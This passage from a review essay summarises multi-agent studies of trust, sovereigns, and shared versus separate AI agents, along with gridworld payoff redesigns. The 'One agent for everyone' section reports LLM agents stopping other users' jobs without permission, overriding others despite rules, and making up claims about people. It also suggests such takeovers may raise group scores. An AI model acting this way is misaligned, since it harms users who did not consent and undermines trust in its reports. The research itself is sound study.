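More recent work changes how agents respond to experience but leaves their rewards selfish. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a trust score between −1 and 1. Good outcomes raise the score, bad outcomes lower it, and a third term pulls it towards its long-run average. An agent relies more on what has worked before when its trust is high and its situation is stable, and explores more when its trust fluctuates.

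Across 30 runs of a gridworld where agents harvested shared resources, agents with trust scores clashed less often over the same resources and left more for later. These clashes were not attacks, because no agent could disable another.

A second experiment tested whether agents could recover from a bad start. A platform carried four units of food down a tower with one agent on each of its four floors. Each agent could take up to two units, and all four could survive if each took one. Agents with trust scores succeeded more than 90% of the time, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. When Chen and colleagues forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, almost no agents cooperated at first. The agents with trust scores recovered to above 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

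In 500-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trusting agents lost a few rounds to opponents that always defected, then gradually stopped cooperating with them. This works when an early mistake does little harm. An agent that learns from outcomes can lower its trust only after something bad has happened, which may be too late if the first attack eliminates it permanently.

An agent can use a rival's reputation to judge the risk of attack before they first meet. *CoopEval* (2026) tests several ways of sustaining cooperation between language-model agents. In one, agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' past interactions. With such a record, an agent can estimate p separately for each rival, so it can remain wary of a known attacker without treating every stranger as one. But the benchmark's four games do not let agents disable each other, so they cannot show whether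 a good record would prevent a first strike.

### Putting a sovereign in charge

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that frightened people would give up their freedom to a sovereign strong enough to enforce peace. *Escaping the State of Nature* tests this idea in a game of farming and invasion, with four Q-learning agents on a 4-by-4 grid. Farming earns an agent one point per turn for every square it owns. When one agent invades another, the invader gains 10 points and the victim loses 25.

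The sovereign is a set of rules rather than another learning agent. After each agent has had a turn, all four vote on whether to submit to the sovereign. If more than half vote yes, nobody can move for the next round, each agent farms the land it has, and everyone gets a bonus. If the vote fails, those who voted yes lose 10 points. Each agent also learns from every other agent's moves as if it had made them itself.

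Invasions fell to zero over 250,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and unreliably. However, a successful vote makes invasion impossible, so the drop shows that the agents learned to vote yes. The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary learners could not learn from the sovereign's bonus even when they received it. The experiment introduced the vote, the bonus and the shared learning together, so it does not show which mattered most.

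A payoff table estimated from one run suggests why a binding vote might help. The payoffs were R = 0.459, T = 0.446, P = 0.455 and S = 0.426, which makes p* about 0.31. Agents with these payoffs have no reason to invade a peaceful neighbour, so a guarantee that nobody will invade is enough to keep the peace. But greed was positive in about a third of 15 runs. In those runs, agents would also need a penalty for invading or a reward for restraint.

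In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let a sovereign emerge among language-model agents. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each started with some land and two days' food. Each day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or donate. A robbed agent could fight back or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate and expected protection from others in return. All its own subordinates also came under the robber.

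In one typical run, every agent was under a single ruler by day 21. The table shows how the mix of actions changed across 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Some of this calm came from the rules, because subordinates could not refuse when a superior robbed them, so resistance had to fall as more agents conceded. Dai and colleagues also compared earlier and later periods of the same runs and had no runs in which agents could not concede, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in robbery came from having a ruler and how much from experience.

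Agents did not always submit to a ruler quickly. Those that could remember only the most recent events took more than 90 days on average, and when Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable responses, agents did nothing but rob and resist. This remedy is also dangerous because the ruler has the right to rob. A power that ends fighting between subordinates can leave them defenceless against the ruler.

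### One agent for everyone

Another way to end a conflict between agents is to have a single agent serve all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single shared agent with separate agents in 77 scenarios. These included researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers sharing a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends arranging a group meal or trip.

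The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send messages. The budget and queue scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another.

| Task | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
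|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group bookings, the shared agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of these failures were not attacks. Many agents in large teams never acted, and others wasted the budget on jobs they could not finish. But in the budget scenarios, any agent could harm another by shutting down its jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. The rules were the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models.

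Stopping a rival's job frees part of the shared budget, so greed alone could explain these takeovers, without fear. The takeovers may also have helped the group. Episodes with takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because some of the cancelled jobs were less valuable. Banning takeovers could therefore reduce the total value of the work, much as removing the beam led to overharvesting in the commons.

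One way around this is to add a team leader. Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions, only the leader could change jobs, so the other agents could no longer interfere with each other. In others, the leader could only give advice. Every version did better than the teams without a leader, so the improvement cannot have come only from taking away the other agents' power to change jobs. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single shared agent.

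Messages between agents were a weaker remedy. A promise to hold back is not binding, and war became less common in Chupilkin's game before any message could have arrived. In the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the agent making the booking had been sent the user's request at least 94% of the time, but had it in its working context when it booked only 47 to 67% of the time. More than half of the Claude teams' episodes included a made-up claim about someone. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, although they still had shared patient notes.

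Enforcing a simple procedure helped more than giving agents written rules. Rules against overriding others improved the Claude teams' bookings, but the overrides continued. In another test, the software blocked a booking until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with this check, 73% of the Opus 5 episodes and 62% of the Sonnet 5 episodes met the user's request, compared with 46% and 30% without it.

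A shared agent has no rival to attack, but its users still want different things. The agent has to decide whose job runs first, and a user who disagrees has no separate agent to object on their behalf. This design also isn't an option when agents from different companies meet on an open network, where a contract or a trusted record may be more practical.

### Redesigning a gridworld

The earlier invented version of Gathering with scarce apples shows how several of these remedies work together. In the original game, a tag takes 10 steps and removes the rival for 90 steps. The table gives the payoffs over 1,000 steps.

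| Design | R | T | P | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 50 | 72 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Removal lasts 30 steps | 50 | 60 | 30 | 20 | none |
| Each agent has its own apples | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Own apples, and removal lasts 30 steps | 50 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 0.67 |
| The same, and a tag takes 15 steps | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Original game with a fine of 2.5 apples per tag | 50 | 47 | 36 | 33 | 0.50 |

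Shortening the time a tagged agent is removed is not enough by itself, because attacking is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Giving each agent its own apples, which it picks at 0.05 per step whether or not its rival is there, removes the greed motive. An agent then has a reason to attack only if it thinks the risk of being attacked is above 22%. Shortening the removal as well raises that threshold to 67%. If tagging also takes longer, being attacked is no worse than fighting, so agents no longer have a reason to attack out of fear.

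The fine works without any change to the map. A lone attacker tags its rival 10 times in 1,000 steps and is fined 25 apples in total. A fine of 3 apples per tag would make it better not to attack, even against a rival that is certain to attack. But with a fine above 4.2 apples per tag, a victim would earn more than it does in peace, so an agent might learn to step in front of its rival's stray shots.

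If 30% of rivals are hostile whatever the design, an agent that cannot tell its rivals apart should attack when apples are private and removal is long, because the threshold is then 22%. Suppose a marker correctly identifies 80% of hostile agents and 80% of peaceful ones. Only about 10% of rivals marked peaceful are hostile, so the agent can safely leave them alone. But 63% of those marked hostile are hostile, so it should attack all of them, including peaceful agents with the wrong marker. A peaceful agent that knows it has the wrong marker should expect these attacks, which gives it a reason to attack first. The shorter removal makes mistakes about a rival less dangerous and raises the threshold to 67%, so the agent should not attack even rivals marked hostile.

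None of these designs fully protects a peaceful agent from a visitor that attacks anyway. In the version where fear disappears, a peaceful victim gets only 16.7 apples instead of 50. The fine provides no compensation if the visitor never agreed to pay it. Agents trained only with peaceful partners may do even worse because they had no reason to learn to dodge.

Training should therefore include some hostile partners, but too many would teach the agents to attack first. With private apples and a long removal, attacking first becomes the better choice when more than 22% of partners are hostile. With the shorter removal, the limit is 67%, so agents can get much more practice at defending themselves.
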